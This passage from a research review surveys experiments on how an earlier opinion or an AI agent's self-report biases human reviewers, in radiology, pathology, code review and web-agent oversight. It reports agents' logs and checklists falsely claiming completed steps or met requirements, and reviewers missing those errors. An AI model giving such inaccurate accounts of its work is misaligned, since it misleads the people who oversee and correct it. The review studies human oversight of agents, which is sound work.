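The overall difference in agreement looks tiny partly because most dogs have few of the 33 conditions, so radiologists agree that most are absent. The effect is clearer around the 60% AI confidence threshold, where a red triangle appears. Findings at 59% and 60% hardly differ except for the triangle. Among radiologists who saw the AI from the start, the share who marked a finding jumped from 20% just below the threshold to 48% just above it. Among those who judged first, it rose from 25% to 40%. After adjusting for the confidence figure itself, the researchers estimated jumps of 24 and 11 percentage points, so seeing the label early roughly doubled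 its influence.

The effect was almost absent for findings that would need urgent care. When the AI flagged one of these, radiologists marked it 67% of the time if they saw the AI's findings from the start and 65% if they judged first. For less serious findings, the figures were 76% and 65%. Fogliato and colleagues did this analysis after seeing the results, so it needs repeating. It suggests that reviewers may be less swayed by a report on the parts of the work that worry them most.

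Judging first did not make the radiologists more accurate overall. On the findings with the most reliable reference answers, those who judged first were correct more often when the AI was wrong (66% against 62%) and slightly less often when it was right (94% against 96%). The AI was right 94% of the time overall, more often than the radiologists, so relying on it less brought them no net gain. Judging first should help more when the source is less reliable. However, the differences in accuracy are small, and Fogliato and colleagues acknowledge that the experiment was too small to detect changes of this size.

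The radiologists who judged first rarely changed their minds. They revised 70 of 10,560 answers, including only about 5% of those where they had disagreed with the AI. They dropped only 18 findings that the AI had not flagged, which bears on the worry that reviewers who read a report late will abandon correct findings because of it. But they were just as reluctant to accept the AI's corrections, adding only 47 findings that it had flagged and they had missed.

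Such stubbornness may be less of a problem with an agent's report. The agent can explain, for example, that staff enter returns as negative quantities, and a developer can check whether that is true. A red triangle gives a radiologist no such reason to reconsider. But an explanation could also make a late report more dangerous, as management's late arguments were for the auditors Fitzgerald and colleagues studied. The veterinary radiologists received only a label and a percentage, without an argument for either.

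The delay did not measurably slow the radiologists. Both groups averaged about 190 seconds per X-ray, although individual speeds varied so much that the study could have missed a moderate difference. The radiologists who judged first found the AI less useful, and when they disagreed with it they were less likely to want a colleague's opinion. A team that delays agents' reports might therefore need a rule about when to ask for a second reviewer.

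Less experienced readers seem more willing to revise their ratings. In *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence* (Cîrlig, Olaru and colleagues, 2026), ten trainee radiologists with 3 to 12 months' experience of breast imaging each rated 223 breasts without AI. Four weeks later, they saw the images again, along with their own earlier ratings and the AI's output, and changed 9.7% of their ratings, 125 upward and 91 downward. Of the cases that two expert radiologists jointly judged suspicious, the trainees rated 72.0% as suspicious the first time and 82.3% the second.

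No group of trainees took a second look without AI, so some of these changes might have happened anyway. The rate also can't be compared directly with the 0.7% among the veterinary radiologists, who were mostly confirming that conditions were absent. But if trainees do revise more readily, delaying the report would protect them less from a bad report, though they would also benefit more from a good one.

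### Second opinions from pathologists

Doctors influence each other in the same way. A pathologist giving a second opinion on a biopsy often receives the first pathologist's diagnosis with the slide. Elmore, Eguchi and colleagues (2022), in *Effect of Prior Diagnoses on Dermatopathologists' Interpretations of Melanocytic Lesions*, tested whether knowing that diagnosis changes the second one. They recruited 149 dermatopathologists, who diagnose skin disease from tissue samples. Each examined 18 biopsies of moles and possible melanomas without seeing any earlier diagnosis, and sorted them into five classes from benign to invasive melanoma.

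At least a year later, the same pathologists examined the same slides again. Nobody told them that they had seen the slides before, according to the University of Washington's *Pathologists giving second opinions are influenced by knowledge of first diagnosis*. For a random selection of cases, the researchers showed them a real diagnosis from another pathologist, always one that was more or less severe than the participant's own first diagnosis. For the other cases, the researchers told them only that no earlier diagnosis was available.

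Pathologists often disagree with themselves when they look at a hard biopsy twice, so some would have changed their diagnosis whatever the researchers showed them. The cases shown without an earlier diagnosis measure how often that happens, which most of the studies of AI suggestions did not account for. Compared with those cases, pathologists who saw a more severe diagnosis were 1.52 times as likely to move to a more severe class than before (95% interval 1.34 to 1.73). Those who saw a milder one were 1.38 times as likely to move to a milder class (1.19 to 1.59).

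MDedge's *Second opinions on melanocytic lesions swayed when first opinion is known* reports that a colleague's diagnosis swayed pathologists even when their own original diagnosis had matched the expert consensus. A more severe diagnosis from the colleague made them 1.96 times as likely to change theirs to a more severe class, and a milder one made them 1.37 times as likely to change to a milder class. The first change could lead to unnecessary treatment and the second to too little.

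The trial shows that an earlier opinion strongly influences experts, but not that second opinions are less accurate overall when the pathologist knows the first one. The researchers showed only diagnoses that differed from the participant's own. A participant who had been right the first time could see only a wrong diagnosis, while one who had been wrong might see the right one and improve. In ordinary practice, the first diagnosis is often correct, and the second pathologist would often have agreed with it without seeing it. The net effect on patients depends on how often the first opinion is right, as it does with AI suggestions.

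The influence may also be weaker or stronger outside the trial. Kathleen Kerr, its senior author, suggests that the effects were large because these biopsies are so hard to diagnose. If so, an agent's report might sway reviewers less on simple errors, such as a missing check, than on disputed points of design. But AJMC's *Second Opinions Likely Influenced by Initial Dermatopathology Diagnosis* (2022) reports that the researchers think they may have underestimated the influence, partly because people may be harder to sway when they know they are being tested.

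Before the trial, 31% of the pathologists had said that first diagnoses did not influence them at all, but they were swayed too. According to MDedge, a more severe first diagnosis made them 1.29 times as likely to raise their own, compared with 1.64 times for those who had admitted to some influence, and the difference between the two groups was not statistically significant. A team therefore can't decide who should see an agent's report first by asking reviewers whether such reports affect them.

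Elmore and colleagues recommend hiding the first diagnosis when the second is meant to be independent, even though most pathologists prefer to see it. If the second pathologist has already read the first one's report, part of their agreement may come from the report. Likewise, a developer's agreement that the quantity check is complete is better evidence if the developer reached that conclusion from the code before reading the agent's report.

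## Code review experiments on what reviewers are shown first

Code review is closer to agent review than auditing or medicine is, because coding agents also produce code for people to review. Researchers can also plant bugs in code and count how many a reviewer finds. But no published experiment appears to have added, removed or falsified the author's description of a code change and then counted the defects human reviewers found. Experimenters have instead varied other things a reviewer sees before or beside the code, such as a colleague's comment, an AI system's review, a hint about difficulty or the order of the files.

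### A colleague's comment about a bug

On most code review sites, reviewers can see earlier reviewers' comments. Spadini, Çalikli and Bacchelli (2020), in *Primers or Reminders?*, suspected that a comment about one bug would lead the next reviewer to find more bugs of that type and overlook others. They recruited 85 people online, about two-thirds of them working programmers, and had each person review one of two small Java code changes. A random half saw a comment from an earlier reviewer, and the rest saw none.

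Each change contained three bugs, two of one type and one of another. The comment pointed out one of the two matching bugs. Spadini and colleagues counted how many people found the second matching bug and how many found the bug of the other type.

In the first change, the matching bugs were failures to handle missing values ("null" in Java) that another part of the program might pass in. Reviewers seldom look for these because they expect the other part to check for them. In the second change, the matching bugs were corner cases, which reviewers normally do look for. These are unusual inputs that the code handles wrongly, like the order for zero items in the shop example.

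| Bug | Found with the comment | Found without it |
|---|---|---|
| First change: missing value, same type as the comment | 13 of 21 (62%) | 2 of 17 (12%) |
| First change: corner case, other type | 14 of 21 (67%) | 14 of 17 (82%) |
| Second change: corner case, same type as the comment | 10 of 22 (45%) | 8 of 25 (32%) |
| Second change: missing value, other type | 13 of 22 (59%) | 16 of 25 (64%) |

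The comment made a statistically significant difference for only one of the four bugs, the one reviewers seldom look for, apparently by reminding them to check for it. Spadini and colleagues therefore see no reason to hide existing comments. Hiding them would make reviewers report the same bugs twice and learn less from each other.

This result counts against the general claim that reading something about the code first stops reviewers from noticing anything else. If that claim were true, people who had just read about missing values should have missed many more corner cases, and vice versa, but they missed only slightly more. Across both changes, 27 of the 43 people who saw a comment found the bug of the other type (63%), compared with 30 of the 42 who saw none (71%). That gap could easily be due to chance, but the samples are too small to rule out a real loss. A standard 95% interval runs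 from about 29 percentage points worse with the comment to 11 points better.

The experiment makes a drastic loss of attention unlikely, but a moderate one is still possible. Spadini and colleagues argue that ten times as many participants would still have shown only a trivial effect if the proportions had stayed the same, but the interval is so wide that the proportions might well have changed.

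A comment that points out a bug is also very different from an author's description saying that all is well. The comment shows that the author has already made one mistake, so the next reviewer has a reason to be suspicious and a specific kind of mistake to look for, whereas the description gives the reviewer a reason to stop looking. The comments in the experiment were also always right and came from someone with no stake in getting the change accepted. In signal detection terms, such a comment might make reviewers more willing to report a fault, while a confident description might make them less willing. The experiment can't show whether this happened, because both changes contained bugs and the results don't include false alarms.

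An agent's self-report is most like such a comment when the agent admits a weakness. If the agent writes that one of its functions doesn't handle missing values, the developer may well check the other functions for the same fault. Asking agents to list known problems therefore seems sensible, although nobody has tested it on reviewers.

After the review, participants who had missed a bug explained why. Some who had missed a corner case said they had assumed the tests covered it. The test code was on the same page whether or not they had seen a comment, so it could reassure them much as an agent's "all tests pass" would. They gave these explanations after learning what they had missed, so the explanations may not be accurate.

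People were also poor judges of what had influenced them. Half of those who read the comment about a corner case and then found the second corner-case bug said the comment had influenced them extremely, but people who hadn't seen the comment found that bug almost as often. Some of the pathologists in the trial by Elmore and colleagues made the opposite mistake and denied being influenced when the data showed they had been.

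### A review written by an AI system

Tufano, Martin-Lopez and colleagues (2024), in *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews*, gave reviewers a full list of problems instead of a single comment. GPT-4 generated the list, so the results reflect an early generation of AI reviewers. The 29 participants, nearly all professional developers, completed 72 reviews of small Java and Python programs in which the researchers had planted 48 issues. Most were maintenance problems, such as duplicated code or documentation that didn't match the code, and the rest were functional bugs.

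The researchers compared three conditions, with 24 reviews in each:

- No AI review: the developer wrote a review from scratch.
- GPT-4's review: the developer started from GPT-4's comments and could keep, change or delete them and add more.
- Complete review: the developer started from comments covering every planted issue. The researchers had written these and had ChatGPT reword them, but told the developer that they were automatic.

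| | No AI review | GPT-4's review | Complete review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planted issues in the final review (median) | 50% | 50% | usually 100% |
| All issues in the final review (mean) | 7.7 | 11.8 | 9.6 |
| Different lines that reviewers commented on | 484 | 371 | 407 |
| Minutes per review (mean) | 42 | 56 | 57 |
| Confidence, from 1 to 5 (mean) | 3.5 | 3.7 | 3.8 |

Tufano and colleagues report that developers kept 89% of the AI's points on average. In the GPT-4 condition alone, they kept an average of 7.1 out of 8.8 points, or about 81%.

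The longer reviews were not better at catching serious problems. Two outside developers rated the severity of each issue from 1 to 3, and the planted issues averaged 2.2, while the additional ones that GPT-4 raised averaged 1.6. Reviews that started from an AI review took longer on average, though the difference was not statistically significant. Developers given the complete review spent about 17 minutes reading and writing comments, presumably because they had to understand each point and check it against the code. Those who wrote everything themselves spent 12 minutes.

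GPT-4's reviews contained 42% of the planted issues on average, and developers who started from them ended with about 50%. Tufano and colleagues conclude that the AI's review biased the developers, who mostly stayed with the places it covered and barely looked for other issues. The line counts support this. Developers with GPT-4's review raised more issues than those without an AI review, but commented on fewer different lines in total (371 compared with 484).

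Another possible explanation is that GPT-4 found the same easy issues that the developers would have found anyway, in which case they could search as hard as usual and still end up near 50%. If its findings had been unrelated to theirs, developers who searched as hard as usual should have reached about 71%, which is the 42% they were given plus half of the remaining 58%. The true overlap was probably somewhere in between, so the figures are evidence that developers searched less, but not proof. The estimates are also imprecise. In the study's statistical model, GPT-4's review had almost no effect on the odds of finding a planted issue, but the 95% interval runs from halving the odds to doubling them. Tufano and colleagues acknowledge that the study may be too small and call for replications.

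The narrower spread of comments matters most for teams that assign two reviewers to a change. If both start from the same AI review, they will probably look in the same places, so the second will add less.

The results seem to conflict with those of Spadini and colleagues, who found little sign that a comment draws attention away from other bugs. The amount of text may explain the difference. A single comment leaves a reviewer plenty of time for the rest of the code, whereas checking nine points can take up most of a session. An agent's self-report often lists many changes, which makes it more like GPT-4's review than like a single comment, but it lists what the agent achieved rather than what is wrong.

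Tufano and colleagues recommend showing the AI's review only after the reviewer has finished inspecting the code. This is sensible given their findings, but they did not test it in any of their three conditions.

The finding about serious issues is probably out of date, because models have improved so much since GPT-4. In one program, GPT-4 missed that a converter to hexadecimal used base 8 instead of base 16, which a 2026 model would very likely notice. But people may still respond the same way to a list that looks thorough. A better list leaves fewer bugs to find, but it may also make reviewers less inclined to look for them. The results for the complete review can't show whether this happens, because that review left no planted issues for developers to find on their own.

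No one appears to have published a replication with a 2025 or 2026 model. The closest experiment is *Evaluating the Impact of Explainable AI on Trust in AI-Assisted Code Review* (Gao, Muñoz Barón and colleagues, 2026), but they collected their data in May 2025 with GPT-4o, another older model. They recruited 34 people who knew Python, about half of them working software developers. Each person decided whether to accept nine small code changes. They saw only GPT-4o's verdict for some changes, the verdict and its reasons for others, and the verdict, reasons and explanations attached to particular lines for the rest.

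Trust in the AI rose with the amount of explanation, from 3.41 to 3.77 to 3.99 out of 5. But agreement with its verdicts was highest, at 89%, when people saw the reasons without the line-by-line explanations. Gao and colleagues suggest that the fullest explanations may have led people to question the verdict more often. If so, a longer self-report could make reviewers trust an agent more without making them accept more of its work.

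However, this is weak evidence about missed errors. Everyone saw a verdict, so the experiment can't show how people would have judged the code without one. People counted as agreeing whether the verdict they followed was right or wrong. A fault in the random assignment also spread the code changes unevenly across the conditions, which could have affected the comparison.

Developers may like having the AI's review first whether or not it helps them. *Rethinking Code Review Workflows with LLM Assistance* (2025) tested two tools with developers at the Swedish company WirelessCar. One showed an AI review at the start, and the other gave help only when asked. The developers generally preferred to start from the AI's review, though this depended on how well they knew the code and how serious the change was. The experiment did not compare how many bugs they found with each tool.

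### A hint about how difficult the code is

A self-report can also affect a reviewer's general impression of the work, for instance if the agent calls its change "a simple fix". Wyrich, Merz and Graziotin (2022), in *Anchoring Code Understandability Evaluations Through Task Descriptions*, tested this kind of hint on 206 computer science students and 50 professionals. Before seeing a piece of Java code, some participants read that an expert system had rated its difficulty at 3 out of 10, others read that the rating was 8, and a third group got no rating. The expert system didn't exist. Everyone then rated how hard the code was to understand, from 1 (very easy) to 10 (very hard).

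| Average rating | Hint of 3 | No hint | Hint of 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy code | 2.6 | 3.8 | 3.1 |
| Hard code | 4.8 | 5.3 | 6.4 |

These averages combine students and professionals, whom the hint affected about equally. For the hard code, ratings moved in the direction of the hint, and the two hint groups differed by 1.5 points. For the easy code, people without a hint gave the highest ratings. Anchoring doesn't explain why a hint of 8 would make code seem easier than no hint, so this may be chance. Over the whole experiment, the hint had a significant effect, but the actual difficulty of the code had an effect more than twice as large.

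Wyrich and colleagues told all the participants that the code was free of bugs, so nobody was looking for any, and the participants' ratings don't measure how many bugs they would have found. A developer who expects simple code might rate it as simpler and still find just as many bugs.

In an earlier experiment that Wyrich and colleagues describe, 43 students saw a made-up difficulty score beside the code, rated the code and worked out what it would output. The score had a large effect on their ratings but no detectable effect on how well they understood the code. With so few students, the experiment could have missed a moderate effect on understanding. Even so, studies that measure only reviewers' opinions of the code could easily exaggerate the harm of a self-report.

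### The order of the files

GitHub and similar sites list the files in a change alphabetically, and most reviewers start at the top. In *First Come First Served*, Fregnan, Braz and colleagues (2022) tested whether file order affects which bugs reviewers find. They asked 106 people, most of them software developers, to review a five-file change with one bug planted in the first file and another in the last. They swapped those two files for about half the participants.

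One bug was a corner case like the zero items in the shop example. Customers at membership levels 2 to 4 should have received a discount, but the code left out level 2. The other was a missing "break" instruction, which made the program charge British customers the wrong shipping cost.

| Bug | Found when its file came first | Found when its file came last |
|---|---|---|
| Corner case | 34 of 56 (61%) | 18 of 50 (36%) |
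| Missing "break" | 26 of 50 (52%) | 24 of 56 (43%) |

The odds of finding the corner-case bug were 64% lower when its file came last. The odds of finding the missing "break" were also lower, but that difference was not statistically significant. Across both bugs, participants found 57% of those in first files and 40% of those in last files. They had the first file on screen for 8.6 minutes on average and the last for 6.1. Yet about three-quarters of them believed the file's position had not affected whether they found the bug.

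These results show that file order can matter even when nobody makes a claim about the code. An experiment on self-reports would therefore need to show every reviewer the files in the same order.

They also suggest that a description could do harm even if reviewers don't believe it. *Does Order Matter?* (Rahman, Codabux and Roy, 2026) cites research in which 44.6% of reviewers departed from alphabetical order, often starting with large changes, tests or files connected to the description. In the shop example, reviewers could therefore reach the file with the unmentioned payment change last. Hiding the description would not necessarily solve this, because which file came last would then depend on alphabetical order.

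Fregnan and colleagues also analysed 219,476 pull requests from real projects and found that files appearing later in a pull request received fewer comments, even after adjusting for the number of changed lines, the number of commenters and whether a file contained tests. This is consistent with the experiment but much harder to interpret, because a comment may concern a variable's name rather than an error, and a reviewer may read a file carefully without commenting.

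Rahman and colleagues looked instead for signs of missed bugs, checking whether files in 330,343 pull requests from 182 projects were later part of a bug fix. This was true of 56.7% of files in first position, rising to 61.5% of files in thirtieth position. The difference is small, and part of it may be unrelated to order, since only very large pull requests have a thirtieth file. Files with review comments were no less likely to need a bug fix later, but complicated files probably attract both comments and bugs, so this doesn't mean the comments were useless.

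### Experiments that changed the author's own text

In February 2026, Pirouzkhah and colleagues wrote that nobody had systematically investigated the role of pull request descriptions. A few experiments have come close to testing whether the code author's text affects what reviewers find, but each measured something else.

*Where AI Use Is Normalized, Author Seniority but Not AI Disclosure Biases Code Review* (Butler, Murphy-Hill and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest of these experiments. In late 2025, 447 Microsoft engineers each reviewed four pieces of code, three of which contained planted bugs. Each piece came with a message that explained its purpose and ended with a sentence saying whether the author had used AI to help generate the code. The page also gave the author's job title, either the most junior engineering grade or a senior one. The researchers assigned the AI statements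 and job titles at random.

The sentence about AI didn't detectably change the reviewers' opinion of the code or its author. This may be because nearly all of these engineers used AI to write code themselves, or because some overlooked the sentence. The senior title raised their ratings of the same code by about 0.15 standard deviations, but it didn't change how many comments they wrote. The difficulty hint also shifted people's opinions of the code without a matching change in what they did.

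Butler and colleagues don't report how many of the planted bugs the engineers found, but the existing data should allow a count because the engineers attached their comments to particular lines. Even that count would show only how reviewers respond to information about who or what wrote the code. An agent's self-report consists mainly of claims about what the code does, and the experiment didn't vary such claims.

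*Same Scrutiny, More Time* (2026) tracked reviewers' eye movements as they read code with and without a label saying a language model wrote it. The researchers planted faults in both kinds of code to make the reviews realistic, but they told participants that their performance would not be assessed and did not measure how many faults they found.

In *Do Comments and Expertise Still Matter?* (2025), programmers solved a JavaScript problem themselves before seeing an AI-generated solution with or without explanatory comments. This resembles delaying an agent's report until reviewers have done their own work, but every programmer followed the same order, so the experiment did not test the effect of the delay. It also measured whether programmers adopted the AI's code, not whether they noticed errors in it.

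*Towards debiasing code review support* (Jetzen, Devroey and colleagues, 2024) describes a prototype that takes tired reviewers through the code author's explanations one by one before they start the review, so that they don't skip anything. In an early trial with three people, nobody skipped a change, but Jetzen and colleagues noted that the guide could bias reviewers' comments. They tested the design on eight people in total and did not count bugs.

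The missing experiment would not be difficult to run. Researchers could reuse the code changes from Spadini and colleagues and replace the earlier reviewer's comment with an accurate description, a false one or none. They would need to add some code without bugs, and they could base the false descriptions on the kinds of mismatch that Gong and colleagues found in agents' pull requests.

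## Experiments with people checking AI agents' work

Besides a summary, many agents give reviewers a trace, which is a log of each step the agent took and why. Like a summary, a trace can contain false claims, and it may be too long to read in full.

### Checking a web-browsing agent

*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies of people checking Magentic-UI, an agent that carries out tasks in a web browser. Each study had 12 participants, all employees of a large technology company who had some experience with agents.

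In the first study, participants ran three tasks at once and could step in while the agent worked. One task was to put a pizza in a restaurant's online cart. A participant who also wanted garlic puffs and fries believed the log when it listed all three items as added, but the cart held only two. The participant could have caught the error by opening the cart. The study had no comparison group, so it is unclear whether this participant would have opened the cart without a log to read.

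That was the only failure in nine completed attempts at the pizza task. Another task was to work out how much a family would save with annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium, and ten of 12 attempts ended with a wrong answer. In six of them, the agent couldn't find the youth price and estimated it. Only three participants noticed, and none of them got the right answer. Many participants concentrated on the final result, and some looked further only when something in it seemed unlikely. An estimated ticket price may seem plausible. One participant said "I'm just gonna trust it" after seeing that the agent was not using the official website.

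In the second study, participants judged finished answers with the help of one of three kinds of summary:

| Summary | What it showed | Accuracy when the agent was wrong | Accuracy when the agent was right | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flowchart | The agent's main steps, in order | 9 of 23 (39%) | 11 of 12 (92%) | 6.5 minutes |
| Citation | A short justification of the answer, linked to screenshots | 12 of 23 (52%) | 10 of 12 (83%) | 6.5 minutes |
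| Specification | A checklist of what the answer had to satisfy, and the agent's assumptions | 15 of 23 (65%) | 12 of 12 (100%) | 8.7 minutes |

The most common reason participants gave for accepting a wrong answer was that the agent's process had looked reasonable. This may be why the flowchart, which emphasised the process, did worst. A sensible list of steps doesn't show that the agent carried out each step properly.

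People may have done best with the specification partly because they worked harder with it. They took longer and went back to the full trace eight times, compared with four times for the flowchart and twice for the citation summary. But each summary came with its own three tasks, so the errors in the specification's tasks may have been easier to find.

Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues wrote all three summaries by hand and followed the agent's trace even where it was false. If the agent had wrongly recorded that it met a requirement, the checklist showed that requirement as met. Such a checklist is therefore a kind of self-report, although it usefully lists what the reviewer should check.

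### A faster interface and more confident mistakes

For the third study, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues built an interface that added a checklist of requirements, a list of assumptions and a short summary to the trace. The checklist showed whether the agent had met each requirement, contradicted it or left it unknown. Twelve new participants each judged eight answers, four with this interface and four with the ordinary trace. Half the answers were wrong.

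The researchers reported the effects as Hedges' g, which expresses the difference between two averages in standard deviations:

g = J × (M₁ − M₂) ÷ s

Here M₁ is the average with the new interface, M₂ is the average with the ordinary trace, and s is the standard deviation of the two sets of results combined. J, a number slightly below 1, corrects for the tendency of small samples to exaggerate differences. For example, participants who caught an error took an average of 230 seconds with the new interface and 271 with the ordinary trace. The difference of −41 seconds is about two-thirds of the standard deviation, which was about 62 seconds, and the corrected effect size is −0.65. By convention, 0.2 is a small effect, 0.5 a medium one and 0.8 a large one.

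| Outcome | Ordinary trace | New interface | Hedges' g | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time taken when catching an error | 271 seconds | 230 seconds | −0.65 | −1.54 to 0.12 |
| Accuracy on all answers | 73% | 77% | 0.18 | −0.52 to 0.94 |
| Confidence when missing an error, from 1 to 7 | 3.6 | 4.8 | 0.85 | 0.01 to 1.88 |

The intervals are so wide that the true rise in misplaced confidence could be close to zero, despite the large estimate, and there may be no time saving.

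The published averages imply that the small gain in accuracy came from rejecting fewer correct answers, not from catching more errors. Participants caught 13 of the 24 wrong answers with each interface, but they rejected two correct answers with the ordinary trace and none with the new interface. They were therefore just as likely to miss an error with the new interface and, if the rise in confidence is real, less likely to think they had missed one. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues suspect that the green check marks were responsible, some of which marked requirements as met when they were not.

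Participants could use the browser freely, and many redid the task themselves, which may have reduced the difference in results between the two interfaces. Several said they wouldn't make that effort in everyday life. The agent ran on GPT-5, which is now old. A newer model would probably make fewer errors, though the remaining ones might be harder to spot.

None of the three studies varied the order in which participants saw information. Participants could always see the agent's answer and full trace, so the results concern the form of a self-report, not its timing.

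### Code that passes its checks

In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) tested whether people noticed errors that nothing on the screen pointed out. The 36 participants each used a coding agent for six short Python tasks. In two tasks, the agent wrote correct code. In two, its code had a silent defect, which broke a requirement but passed the automatic checks. In the other two, a defect made the checks fail, and a comment explained the problem. The instructions warned all participants that the checks covered only basic functions.

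Participants fixed 28 of the 71 silent defects with a usable result (39%). In 79% of the misses, they rated their confidence that the code met every requirement at 4 or 5 out of 5. Some defects were much harder than others. Nine of 12 people fixed code that ignored refunds instead of subtracting them, but only one of 12 fixed code that merged two classes when one began at the moment the other ended. That is a boundary error, like the shop's check that lets through an order for zero items.

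Participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they found the silent defect and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they missed it. People who find a defect also need time to repair it, so this difference doesn't prove that five more minutes of checking would have exposed the missed defects.

Participants went beyond the passing checks in 65 of the 71 cases, but in 23 of those the extra check was generic, such as rerunning the supplied example or asking the agent to check its own code. In 40 cases they tested something specific to the task, and in 35 of these the result could have exposed the defect. They overlooked the evidence in five of the 35 cases, and in four others they recognised the defect but failed to fix it. Participants most often went wrong earlier, when they chose what to test. A self-report that named the cases the agent had tested might help reviewers choose, provided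 they then thought about the cases it left out.

A visible failure seemed to make people more careful, but only briefly. They fixed 12 of 24 silent defects in the task straight after a visible failure, but only one of 11 when a task with correct code came in between. The second figure comes from six people. Overall, participants fixed about 40% of silent defects whether or not they had already encountered a visible failure. The share they fixed rose more between the two halves of the session, from 28% to 51%, after they saw how their first three solutions had done. Practice could explain some of that improvement, and their confidence hardly changed.

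Beginners fixed 17% of the silent defects, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced programmers 57%. Experience with AI agents made no detectable difference. Practice at delegating work therefore doesn't seem to make up for not knowing the programming language, although the experiment included only six beginners and seven advanced programmers.

All participants could read the agent's responses in an on-screen panel throughout. Dissanayake and colleagues don't describe what those responses claimed about the finished code. They varied whether the code was correct and whether the checks passed, but not what the agent said or when participants saw it. People often missed silent defects with the agent's messages in view, but they might have missed just as many without them. The researchers also don't report how often people needlessly changed correct code, so the false alarm rate is unknown.

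### Experiments that changed what people saw

No experiment from 2025 or 2026 appears to have randomly assigned people to read an agent's report before checking its work, after checking it, or not at all. Several resemble this design in one respect, usually by comparing an AI's answer alone with the same answer plus an explanation.

Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati ran the most informative of these experiments, reported in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (2026). They randomly divided 125 people into five equal groups and asked each person to judge eight AI answers to hard exam problems in mathematics, physics and chemistry. Half the answers were wrong. The participants had finished high school but mostly couldn't solve the problems themselves. For d′ and c in the table, rejecting a wrong answer counts as a detection, so a higher c means people were more ready to accept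 answers.

| What people saw with the answer | Accepted when right | Accepted when wrong | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60.4% | 54.2% | 0.16 | 0.18 |
| Summary of the model's reasoning | 66.0% | 51.0% | 0.39 | 0.22 |
| Full reasoning | 75.0% | 54.0% | 0.57 | 0.39 |
| Argument that the answer was right | 74.0% | 58.0% | 0.44 | 0.42 |
| Arguments for and against | 67.7% | 46.9% | 0.54 | 0.19 |

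Measured by d′, people who saw the full reasoning told right answers from wrong ones about as well as people who saw the arguments for and against, although Palod and colleagues conclude that only the arguments really helped. The people who saw the full reasoning were also more willing to accept answers, so they accepted more right ones but didn't reject any more wrong ones. Each group made only about 100 judgments of wrong answers, so differences of less than about 14 percentage points could easily be due to chance, and all the differences in how often people accepted wrong answers are smaller than that.

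The first two groups resemble reviewers working with the report withheld and reviewers who read it first, and the summary did no visible harm. But the participants had no practical way to check the answers, whereas a developer can read or run the code, so the experiment can't show whether a summary makes reviewers check less.

*Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions* (2026) tested 86 participants who could examine the work itself. Assertions are statements in a program about what must be true when it runs. Participants judged 74% of correct assertions accurately but only 49% of incorrect ones, with similar confidence in both. Explanations in ordinary language gave no overall benefit. In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026), people followed an AI's predictions more often when they saw explanations. Much of the increase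 came from wrong predictions, and overall accuracy barely changed. An agent's persuasive report on its own work could have a similar effect, though this pattern comes from an exploratory analysis.

The form of an explanation can also matter. In *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?*, Lim, Shin and Hong (2026) showed 50 people a model's reasoning in six formats, sometimes with planted errors. People preferred formats that set out a plan or divided the problem into parts, but they were better at finding the errors in plain step-by-step reasoning. The preferred formats also led to more false alarms on correct reasoning. A team that chooses a report format by asking reviewers what they like could therefore end up with less accurate reviews.

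Delayed reports could create a different problem, because reviewers who have already approved an agent's work might skim a report that agrees with them and miss a false claim about testing. In *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* (2025), everyone made a decision before seeing the AI's suggestion and explanation. They were right 65.5% of the time at first and 72.3% after seeing the suggestion. The researchers hid an attention test in one explanation, and 87% of the people who saw that test failed it. In every such case, the AI had agreed with the person's first choice, on the easiest task in the set. Since nobody saw the AI's suggestion first, the experiment can't show whether the order improved decisions.

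*Plausible Is Not Enough* (Rahman, Alam and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment in which Singh and colleagues varied whether code revisions were labelled as human or AI work, and 385 developers decided whether to accept them. The label had no clear effect, but developers accepted more incorrect revisions when the code was more complex. In a separate survey of 239 practitioners, 61.1% said they required more evidence for AI-written pull requests than for human ones, but the survey didn't measure whether they checked more.

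*DiscoveryAgent* (November 2026) has a design closer to real agent review. It had machine-learning researchers spend up to an hour looking for planted errors in an agent's research report, with its code available. One group also had AI tools for auditing the work, but both groups had the report, so comparing them doesn't test the effect of reading it. *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (2025) compared people doing web tasks themselves with people overseeing an agent, which tests delegation rather than the effect of reading a report.

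### How many reviews an experiment needs

A study of 12 people can reveal that a reviewer may believe a false log, and it can show how people explain their decisions. Measuring a moderate change in the detection rate takes far more. Suppose reviewers find 60% of faults without the self-report and 45% after reading it first. Researchers usually want an experiment with 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of finding a statistically significant difference if the true difference is this large. With the usual 5% threshold for significance, the number of reviews needed in each condition is:

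n = [1.96 × √(2p(1 − p)) + 0.842 × √(p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂))]² ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

Here p₁ is 0.60, p₂ is 0.45 and p is their average, 0.525. This gives (1.384 + 0.588)² ÷ 0.0225, or about 173 reviews of faulty work per condition. The third study by Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues had 24 per interface. Even if those reviews had all been independent, the study would have had less than a one in five chance of detecting a fall from 60% to 45%. It could reliably have detected only a much larger fall, such as one from 60% to 20%.

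The 173 reviews are enough only if they are independent, as they would be if each came from a different person. Reviews by the same person tend to have similar results, because a careful reviewer is careful every time. Researchers allow for this by multiplying the number of reviews by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of reviews per person and ρ measures how similar one person's results are. If each person reviews eight faulty artifacts and ρ is 0.2 (an invented but plausible value), the multiplier is 2.4. The experiment then needs about 415 reviews, or 52 people, per condition. All three conditions together need 156 people, and each person would also have to review some sound work.

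The experiment would need fewer people if each person worked under all three conditions, because each could serve as their own comparison. But one condition might affect the next. If people do briefly lose trust after seeing a failure, a reviewer who catches a false report in the first task may distrust every later report, at least for a while.

### AI reviewers

Teams also use AI models to check agents' work, and researchers can run hundreds of these reviews cheaply. The results matter to anyone who uses AI reviewers, but they aren't evidence of how people behave.

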